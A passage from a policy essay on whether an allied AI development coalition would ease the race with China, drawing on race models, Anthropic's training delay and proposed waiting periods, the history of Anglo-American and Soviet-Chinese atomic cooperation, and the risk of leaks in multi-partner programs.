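Lower hostility would also help. At *e* = 0.5, the leader in the first row could keep its safety at 0.4 instead of 0.2. To win, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 0.2 chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the second team, so it would gain nothing by reducing its safety to win.

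A coalition therefore eases the race only if it absorbs the leader's nearest rivals or slows them down. A leading American company's nearest rivals are the other American companies, followed by the Chinese developers. Amodei describes the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If the United States formed a coalition with Britain, Canada and Japan but left its own companies competing, the pressure on each company would stay the same. If it merged those companies into one project, the nearest rival would be several months further back, but it could do that without allies. The allies can add control over hardware, as in the fourth row.

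The bridge powers' project corresponds to the last row. If it succeeded, it would put another competitor close behind the current leader, which would then have less room for precautions. The effect would be smaller if the newcomer were a friend. For example, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapons program, whereas Russia might.

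Rivals can also agree on limits without merging. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes that AI companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. Common standards and limits would address the rivalry between American companies more directly than adding allies that have no frontier developer.

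### How China might respond

The comparisons so far have changed the number of rivals while holding their hostility constant. A coalition against China could reduce the number of rivals but increase the hostility between them. In the bottom row of the first table, the danger stays at 67 percent if the number of teams falls from five to two while hostility rises from 0.5 to 1.

Stafford and colleagues examined the laggard's behavior in a more detailed model, in which two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state decides whether to wait, use the most powerful version it can make, or use a weaker one that it understands better. Both states want to win the race, but they would rather lose than have a disaster.

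If the laggard is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and a clear lead is safer than a close race. But a hostile laggard that is close enough to win by cutting corners will cut them. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete less recklessly.

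This is a serious problem for the lead-time argument. China has excellent researchers, its models are months behind, and its relations with the United States are tense, so it looks more like a laggard that could catch up than one with no hope of doing so. A two-year lead might persuade China to stop competing, but it might also make it desperate, and nobody can say how long a lead would have to be to discourage it. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their model as a reason to adjust the gap between great powers. They think institutions that build trust may work better.

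There is little evidence about how China would react. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun." This shows that one expert was alarmed, but not that China sped up its AI development in response.

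Anthropic says there is little evidence that export controls will help China build its own advanced chip industry, and notes that Beijing began its main industrial programs years before the controls. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have given China a reason to continue it at greater expense. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anyone who proposes a coalition should have an answer, particularly if the plan includes cutting off trade.

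Anthropic argues that talks about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Theory only partly supports this. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain holds only if the lead is neither too short nor too long. Some cooperation is also possible with the current gap between the United States and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei applauds the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

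An agreement could also include China from the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The treaty would run for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about as long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. In terms of the race model, such a treaty restrains the nearest rival without requiring a merger, but it works only if each side can check what the other is doing.

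### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A lead makes development safer only if the leader is willing to let it shrink. In the favorable scenario Anthropic describes for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules, but a growing gap means the leader is advancing faster than its rival, so it is not using much of its lead to slow down.

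Staying ahead can also make others hurry. Amodei's company, Anthropic, tries to set an example that competitors will copy. He says the example is more powerful when Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that a company could set a good example from second place. A coalition that built a lead so that it could be careful would face the same problem.

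Even safety research can have unwanted effects. Stafford and colleagues describe risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose a state can use a powerful system with a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster or a weaker one with a 5 percent chance, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15 percent, and the state switches to it. The state now runs three times the risk it did before, even though the technology has become safer. If the researchers had reduced the powerful system's risk to 3 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer.

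These figures are invented, but they show why a small improvement can be worse than none. This is less likely when hostility is high, because states may already be using their most powerful systems, in which case any improvement reduces the danger. A coalition of cautious governments would have to be more careful, since a partial fix might be just enough to persuade them to use such systems.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement is good evidence that competitors see the race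 as a shared problem. However, it does not commit anyone to slowing down, and developing the international tools would not require an allied project.

Two rival executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, also responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress.

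### What a delay buys

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

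Anthropic, a leading company, slowed part of its work for six weeks without a coalition and with competitors only a few months behind. The delay was shorter than its lead, which is consistent with the race model, in which a leader can take precautions up to a limit that depends on the gap. It also shows that competition does not rule out all restraint. But the decision was voluntary, and Anthropic's research continued during the slowdown.

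That research makes a large difference to what the delay achieved. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that postponing the run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic gets six more weeks to protect its weights before the next model exists, but the field as a whole hardly slows down.

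Waiting before using a new model for research would do more. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

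Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The gain is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

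If the governments in a joint project voted to postpone a training run but let research continue, they might gain time to improve security but delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. To delay those capabilities longer, they would have to restrict the research itself, for example by limiting the computing power developers can use for it, an approach Lifland favors.

How much time would be enough is disputed. In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve alignment. The current American lead is about seven months, so even using all of it would not provide that much time. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about long enough, provided the coalition could build it without provoking China and protect it from theft.

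Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If he is right about the time required, a coalition without China could not gain enough time by itself, however many allies joined.

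## Why did the wartime atomic partnership break down, and what followed?

A coalition can use a lead only while its members stay together. The closest precedent for an allied frontier AI project is the American, British and Canadian partnership that built the atomic bomb. That partnership broke down within a year of the war's end, and Britain then needed twelve years to restore cooperation.

### Britain's early lead

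In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make an extremely powerful bomb. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, took up the idea and predicted in July 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. By September Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had agreed to go ahead. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

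Britain had already shared other secrets with the United States. In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, led a mission to Washington that offered the Americans much of Britain's best military technology without demanding anything specific in return, though Britain wanted access to American factories. The most valuable item was the cavity magnetron, which generated short radio waves powerful enough for compact radar sets. The Americans soon set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop it. The exchange worked without a treaty because each side had something the other needed immediately. The physicist John Cockcroft, a member of the mission, also discussed uranium research with the Americans and found their work smaller and less advanced than Britain's.

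In late 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint atomic project, but the British were unenthusiastic. They thought they were ahead, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him against letting the Americans build the uranium separation plant. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at his mercy.

A year later the positions had reversed. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain's program, code-named Tube Alloys, lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset."

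Britain mainly contributed ideas, which lost most of their bargaining value once the Americans knew them. An ally that brought only training methods to an AI project might lose its leverage in the same way, while one that supplied chipmaking machines would keep its leverage as long as nobody else could make them.

### The Americans stop sharing

Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb again in June 1942 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York. Churchill came away believing they would share the work as equals. But they did not put the terms in writing, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit reports no official record of what they said.

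In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, asked for clear instructions on what to tell the British in *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942). He also requested at least $315 million for the project. Roosevelt accepted a rule that the Americans would share only what Britain could use during the war. Bush and his colleague James Conant suspected that the British wanted the other information for their industry after the war, partly because the head of Tube Alloys, the British atomic project, came from the chemical company ICI. Brown also blames General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, whom he describes as Anglophobic.

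In a telegram of February 16, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), Churchill complained that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs." The State Department's *List of papers* for that spring includes further appeals on February 27 and March 20. In mid-April the British ambassador was still asking for an answer. Britain had little leverage because it could not build the plants itself.

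### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the quarrel at Quebec on August 19, 1943. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five clauses:

1. The two countries would never use the bomb against each other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent. This is a third-party rule, a promise not to pass on a partner's secrets without permission.
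4. The president would decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree on the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

Three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian sat on the committee, although Canada had not signed the agreement. The fifth clause also set different rules for sharing different kinds of knowledge. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange ideas fully with others working on the same part of the research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements if they helped finish the bomb sooner.

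So Britain had the weakest rights to information about production plants. This was the area it knew least about, and it would need that knowledge if it later built a bomb alone. The restriction made sense in wartime, when duplicate factories would have wasted resources, but it also meant that a formally joint project could leave one partner unable to continue without the other.

Churchill wanted the partnership to last, hoping that an Anglo-American atomic monopoly would secure the peace as well as win the war, according to a US Department of Energy history. American officials had approved a narrower arrangement. Bush later explained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive) that he had recommended the terms for wartime exchange but had expressly given no advice on the political and postwar points.

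Few people in London knew the terms either. When members of Parliament questioned Churchill about the agreement in 1954, he accepted that the War Cabinet might never have discussed it (Hansard, 1954). He had sent the cabinet a telegram, but an official had crossed out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink. Clement Attlee, Churchill's wartime deputy, said that ministers knew some agreement existed but not what was in it.

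In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed another note at Hyde Park. They promised "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, until both countries agreed to end it. Bush learned of the note days later. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy available, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

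### What could French scientists tell Paris?

The third-party rule caused trouble before the war ended, because Britain already had French partners. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had fled to Britain in June 1940 with France's stock of heavy water, which is used to control nuclear reactions. They later worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Britain had bargained with them over their patents before the Quebec Agreement.

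After the liberation of Paris in August 1944, the French scientists wanted to talk to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicist whose laboratory they had left, who was by then a Communist. Anderson feared that shutting France out would push it toward the Soviet Union, so he allowed Halban to visit Joliot-Curie that November. Groves considered the visit a breach of the Quebec Agreement because Halban could hardly discuss his work without revealing something about the American project.

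Both positions were reasonable. Britain had obligations to scientists who had brought it their knowledge, and the Americans had not agreed to let Britain meet those obligations by sharing American secrets. A coalition working on AI would have the same difficulty if a member had earlier research agreements with outsiders, or employed scientists who expected to take their knowledge home. Members could avoid some of this difficulty by declaring such commitments before they shared anything.

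### How the McMahon Act ended sharing

The Quebec Agreement's one aim was to finish the bomb as quickly as possible for common safety during the war. Once the war ended, the partners wanted different things. On November 16, 1945, President Harry Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee, and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, but they did not define the phrase.

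Arneson's State Department memorandum of about 1953, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the disagreement that followed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material. American officials doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where publicity could damage the talks on international control of atomic energy.

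Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own wartime projects voluntarily and was entitled to help with its new one. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, from which they benefited, but not on information. Truman answered that he had understood the memorandum to cover only basic science, and not to require help with building plants. Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support the British reading, but King declined, according to the State Department (1946).

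Congress was meanwhile considering a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to transfer the American program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Early versions allowed some exchange of science with other countries. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped those who wanted stricter secrecy. The title of one section changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information." According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate passed the bill on June 1 and the House on July 20. Truman signed it in August.

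The McMahon Act created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered atomic weapons, their materials and the production of power. Unauthorized disclosure could carry the death penalty. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the act barred exchanges about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In January 1947 all five commissioners told the British diplomat Roger Makins that the act prohibited continuing the wartime partnership, whatever the British thought of the earlier promises.

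Congress had passed the act without knowing what those promises were. In May 1947 members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain. Senator Tom Connally was astonished to hear that the British knew how to make the bomb. A week later Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told the committee about the consent clause. Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg were outraged that Britain held a veto over the use of the most powerful American weapon. They pressed the administration to end the veto.

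Congress might have voted differently if it had known about the Quebec Agreement. Churchill told the House of Commons in April 1954 that he had shown the agreement to McMahon, who said that knowing of it would have prevented the act. McMahon was dead by then, so Churchill's word is the only evidence that he said this. Hickenlooper and Vandenberg's anger suggests that disclosure might have ended the veto sooner, although Congress could have left more room for technical exchange.

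The wartime promises did not bind Congress because they were executive agreements, which a president makes without the Senate's consent. Such an agreement may commit an administration, but American officials must follow any conflicting law that Congress passes. Churchill called the Quebec Agreement "solemn, formal, and official," and said the question of ratification never arose because the matter was too secret.

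A treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so senators would have known about the commitment they were breaking. But a later act of Congress can override a treaty in US domestic law. Allies in MacAskill's draft treaty would face the same risk. Those in Belfield's partnership would have even less protection, because they would have only a right to notice or consultation.

Truman had refused to help with the British reactors months before he signed the act, so the act was not the sole cause of the breakdown. The Hillsdale College Churchill Project describes the American refusal as more a symptom than a cause, because Washington no longer saw Britain as an equal in leading the world. The order of events supports this view. The act mainly turned a policy of not helping into a legal prohibition that later presidents could not reverse by themselves.

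### What Britain's uranium bought

Britain had uranium that the Americans needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up a stockpile it could not yet use. American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity without that stockpile and Britain's share of Congo ore. Britain also had influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, and in South Africa, which was likely to become a large supplier.

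In December 1947 the two sides began negotiating, along with Canada. The British had instructions not to give up any of the stockpile, which was about 3,200 tons, but they agreed to the main American demands. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the United States would get all Congo production for two years and another 250 tons that had been bound for Britain. British stocks would shrink to a small fraction of what they had been.

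The new arrangement, called the modus vivendi and dated January 7, 1948, replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain could exchange information with the United States in nine areas, including health and safety, radioactive isotopes and the design of power reactors that run on natural uranium. Lovett told the committee that the United States stood to learn more than it gave.

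He had an obvious reason to make the deal sound favorable to senators who disliked the old one, but Arneson's later account is consistent with his. Under the arrangement, the United States consistently received most of the available ore and shared less information than the British wanted.

Control of scarce uranium had brought Britain into the negotiations but had won it little of the technology. Vandenberg wanted to make economic aid depend on uranium. American officials kept the two subjects formally separate, but Lovett warned the British that Congress might intervene while it was considering aid to Europe. Britain was too poor to ignore the warning. Allies who expect their hold on the chip supply chain to give them a say over American AI should consider what else Washington could withhold from them.

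The form of the agreement was also weak. The negotiators wrote it into the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee to avoid registering it with the United Nations, and Lovett explained that it did not need a Senate vote. This time, however, he told the Joint Committee what was in the agreement.

The partners softened the third-party rule. Instead of requiring mutual consent, they promised not to disclose classified atomic information to others "without due prior consultation." By April 1954 even that seemed out of date to the British. Makins (1954), in *Text of letter from Sir R. Makins to Mr. Lewis L. Strauss*, wrote that circumstances had changed since 1948, when almost no information belonged to one country alone. When a partner has its own secrets, it is harder to decide which ones the others may control.

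### The British bomb and the return to sharing

A small group of ministers secretly decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. Attlee left out the main economic ministers, who might have objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it" and argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

Cooperation nearly resumed after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but the exposure of a spy in the British program ended the talks. Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952. The test did not restore the partnership, because the United States exploded a far more powerful hydrogen bomb a month later. In April 1954 Churchill told Parliament that the two countries had no agreement to exchange information on the design or production of weapons. That July his government decided to build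 a hydrogen bomb too.

The change came in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans feel vulnerable. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed that month. He made this decision before Britain had proved it could make a hydrogen bomb, which it first tested successfully in November, although British progress by October must have made sharing easier to defend.

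The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment to the atomic energy law that made it possible. It came into force on August 4, according to the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). Unlike the wartime promises, this agreement was public and was based on an act of Congress.

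The Mutual Defense Agreement has lasted ever since. Its Article III bis, which covers transfers of nuclear material and equipment, used to have an expiry date, most recently December 31, 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom removed that date in July 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

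The amended law allowed the closest cooperation only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and the preamble to the agreement uses the same words. This made sense for security, because a country that already has the bomb can learn less that is dangerous from its partner. But it also rewarded an ally for building the weapon alone. If the United States shared its most sensitive AI work only with allies that had their own frontier models, it would give allies without one a similar reason to build one.

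Some British engineers did not regret the separation. Sir Leonard Owen, quoted by the UK Defence Journal, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves. Working alone may have improved their skills, but Britain paid for reactors, a separation plant and years of research to relearn what its ally already knew. One of those reactors, at Windscale, caught fire in 1957.

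### Moscow withdraws from the Chinese program

Soviet nuclear help to China followed a similar course in less time. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese archives to argue that Nikita Khrushchev first offered help with civilian nuclear energy in 1954 because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. The Soviets built a research reactor in China and trained its scientists. Mao intended from the start to use this help as the basis for a weapons program.

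In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt to remove him, and Mao promptly backed him again. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China with weapons, including missile technology and a sample atomic bomb. But the following summer China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over a captured American missile that the Soviets wanted to study.

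On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership refused to send China the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) said that the Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that the talks might collapse if the West learned of the transfer. It added that China had no immediate use for the design because it would need at least two more years to produce bomb material. Soviet advisers were to keep helping China's nuclear industry in the meantime, but the last of them had gone home by August 1960.

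Shen and Xia's explanation fits this better than the letter's. A government worried only about the test talks could have delayed the bomb and left its advisers in place, as the letter promised. Still, the stated reason has a parallel in 1946, when American officials refused to do anything for Britain that might compromise the talks at the United Nations. A government negotiating with its rivals may find close cooperation with an ally inconvenient, particularly if the cooperation would arm the ally. A US-led AI coalition that also sought an agreement with China could face the same conflict.

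The Soviet withdrawal left China with unfinished designs, missing equipment and too few experts. This may have slowed the program considerably, but Soviet aid had already helped China create a nuclear industry. If anything, Mao became more determined. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project took the code name 596 after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. China also built a new, secret design center because the Soviets knew where all the old sites were. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964.

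### Skybolt

The cancellation of Skybolt in late 1962 was a different kind of withdrawal, since the alliance remained intact and the United States acted for reasons of its own. Skybolt was an American missile that bombers could launch from a long distance. Eisenhower had promised it to Macmillan in 1960, and Britain then abandoned its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak. President John Kennedy's administration decided to cancel Skybolt because it was expensive and had failed its early tests, and the United States had better missiles on land and in submarines.

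The Americans made this decision largely for budget reasons, but it threatened to make Britain's bomber force obsolete and caused a political crisis there. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December, and Kennedy offered him Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile. Britain would supply its own submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, but could use it independently when its supreme national interests were at stake. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

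Within weeks of the cancellation, Britain gained a better missile to replace the one it had lost, but it also became more dependent on American supplies. Kennedy offered similar terms to Charles de Gaulle of France, who refused and continued with an independent force.

### Do excluded allies build their own?

Britain and China did, but in each case the ally had made plans before the supplier withdrew.

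| Withdrawal | Main trigger | The ally's earlier plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from Britain, 1946 | End of the war and a new secrecy law | Plutonium production, from September 1945 | British bomb about six years later |
| Soviet Union from China, 1959–60 | Distrust of Mao; test-ban talks | A weapons program, from 1954 | Chinese bomb about five years after the first refusal |
| United States cancels Skybolt, 1962 | Cost and test failures | Britain already had its own warheads | American Polaris missiles in British submarines |

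Exclusion made the work slower and more expensive and removed the supplier's influence over how the ally did it, but it did not create the wish for a bomb in either country. The effect on speed and expense is partly guesswork, because nobody knows how quickly Britain would have built a bomb with American help, or whether it would have built one at all. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he wondered whether Britain needed only "the art rather than the article," meaning the knowledge of how to make bombs without a stock of them. A reliable partner might have made it easier for Britain to settle for the knowledge alone.

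The cases also make success by excluded allies look more common than it is, because historians pay most attention to the allies that succeeded. Like Britain and China, France succeeded, testing a bomb in 1960 after being kept out of the wartime project. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programs under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. They depended on the United States for their defense, and Washington was willing to use that dependence. Refusing to share can stop an ally if the refusal comes early and the ally would lose more by continuing than the technology is worth to it. By the time they were refused help, Britain in 1946 had scientists who had helped design the bomb, and China in 1959 was already building a nuclear industry.

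Most allies that use American AI today are closer to Britain's position with Skybolt than to its position in 1946. They depend on a finished product that someone else can cancel, often for reasons unconnected with them. Replacing it with a frontier model of their own would take chips and money that few of them have. But they have an alternative that Macmillan lacked. They can download a Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best American one. If the United States withheld a model, an ally might therefore turn to a rival's technology long before it built anything itself.

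## Do more partners mean more leaks?

In 1946 the news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped persuade Congress to stop sharing atomic secrets, on the view that every partner gives spies another way in. Basic probability supports that view. Suppose that thieves have some chance of breaching each partner in a given year, and that a breach at one partner makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one breach is then

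1 − Π(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the yearly risk for partner *i*. Each term in the brackets is the chance that one partner gets through the year safely, and Π means multiplying those chances together.

Nobody has measured each partner's real risk of a breach, so the individual risks in this example are invented. If four partners had annual risks of 1, 1, 2 and 5 percent, the chance of at least one breach would be 8.8 percent a year (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 60 percent over ten years. One of the safest partners working alone would have a risk of 1 percent a year. If all four kept their risk to 1 percent, the combined risk would be 3.9 percent a year. Reducing only the weakest partner's risk to 1 percent would achieve most of that improvement, bringing the combined risk to 4.9 percent.

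### The right comparison

The calculation compares a coalition with one country working alone while the other three do nothing. If those three would otherwise run their own frontier programs, thieves would have four targets either way and the same 8.8 percent chance of getting into at least one, but what they found would differ. The next table assumes that the country with the best program has a 1 percent risk.

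| Arrangement | Yearly chance of any breach | Yearly chance of losing the best program's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 1% | 1% |
| Four separate national programs | 8.8% | 1% |
| Joint program, every partner holds everything | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| The same, with every partner at 1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Joint program, secrets stay at the safest site | 1% | 1% |

Under full sharing, anyone who can breach the least secure partner can steal the leader's secrets. In the last row, partners use the model and vote on what happens to it without holding its secrets. If they also closed their own programs, thieves would have fewer targets than before.

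The formula counts every breach equally, which is misleading when partners hold different secrets. A better measure multiplies each partner's risk of a breach by the harm a breach there would cause. If losing everything causes 100 points of harm, four partners who all hold everything have an expected loss of about 9 points a year, including 5 from the least secure partner. If that partner instead holds only test results worth 10 points, its share falls to 0.5 points, which halves the total to about 4.5 even though no partner's security has improved.

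Breaches are not really independent, either. A flaw in software that all four partners use could expose them together. If their breaches always coincided, the chance of at least one would be only 5 percent, but every breach would affect all four. An intelligence service that can get the same secret from any of the partners will also concentrate on the easiest target, which raises that partner's risk.

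### The atomic spies

The wartime atomic partnership is a real but small test. These seven people are among the Soviet Union's best-known sources on the American, British and Canadian work.

| Spy | Came through | Position | Knew about | Publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Britain | Physicist in New York and at Los Alamos | Uranium separation, plutonium bomb | 1950 |
| Alan Nunn May | Britain | Physicist in Montreal | Reactors, uranium samples | 1946 |
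| Donald Maclean | Britain | Diplomat in Washington | Uranium supplies, policy | 1951 |
| Theodore Hall | United States | Physicist at Los Alamos | Plutonium bomb | Mid-1990s |
| David Greenglass | United States | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Explosive lenses for the bomb | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | United States | Army technician at Los Alamos | Firing circuits for detonators | 2019 |
| George Koval | United States | Army health officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Production plants, polonium | 2007 |

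More of the spies were American, but the project also had far more Americans. *British scientists and the Manhattan Project*, a history of the mission that Britain sent to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, counts two dozen scientists. Oasis Albuquerque, announcing a talk by the laboratory's senior historian, gives the same number for those who "came by way of Britain." Several of them, including Fuchs, were refugees from continental Europe. Los Alamos employed about 2,000 people, out of roughly 125,000 on the entire American project at its peak.

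One of the 24 members of the British mission was a known spy (4.2 percent), compared with three of the 2,000 Americans at the same laboratory (0.15 percent). By that measure, a member of the mission was about 28 times as likely to be a known spy as an American there.

This ratio is very fragile. If Fuchs had stayed in Birmingham, the British rate at Los Alamos would have been zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for one case in 24 runs from 0.1 to 21 percent, which includes the American rate. If the four Los Alamos spies had been distributed at random among the staff, the chance of at least one being in the British mission would still have been about 5 percent. Everyone in the mission was also a scientist, while the American total includes clerks, guards and technicians, who had less to give away. Seborer's exposure more than seventy years after the war suggests that the American count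 may still be incomplete.

How the British spies gained access is better evidence than the ratio. Fuchs was already passing secrets to Moscow in 1941, when he worked on Britain's modest research program. The partnership took him to Los Alamos, where the bomb was being designed. General Groves's security officers had accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were reliable, so an error in British vetting exposed American secrets. With separate programs, Fuchs could still have betrayed British research, but not what he learned at Los Alamos.

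The Soviet Union would have learned about the plutonium bomb without Fuchs, because Hall and Greenglass were also spying at Los Alamos. But Fuchs understood the physics better than Greenglass did, and Soviet scientists could check his reports against Hall's. A second leak of the same secret can therefore be valuable, especially to a government that suspects the first is a trick.

From 1947 to 1948, Maclean was the British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had created to manage the partnership. He could not have explained how to build a bomb, but he knew how much uranium the partners expected to get and how they planned to divide it, which helps a rival estimate how many bombs they can make. Dividing a project into compartments does little to stop leaks from an official who coordinates the compartments. An AI coalition's liaison office might have the same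 weakness, because its staff would know about test failures, chip deliveries and launch dates even if they never saw the code.

Keeping the British out would have meant losing their contributions. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The British Mission*, the historian David Kaiser says that the mission's physicists did valuable work, although not all of them were trustworthy. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs, a German refugee with a Communist past, might still have admitted Peierls, whereas a ban on foreign partners would have excluded both. Britain tightened its vetting only after the secrets had leaked.

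### How Khan took Urenco's designs

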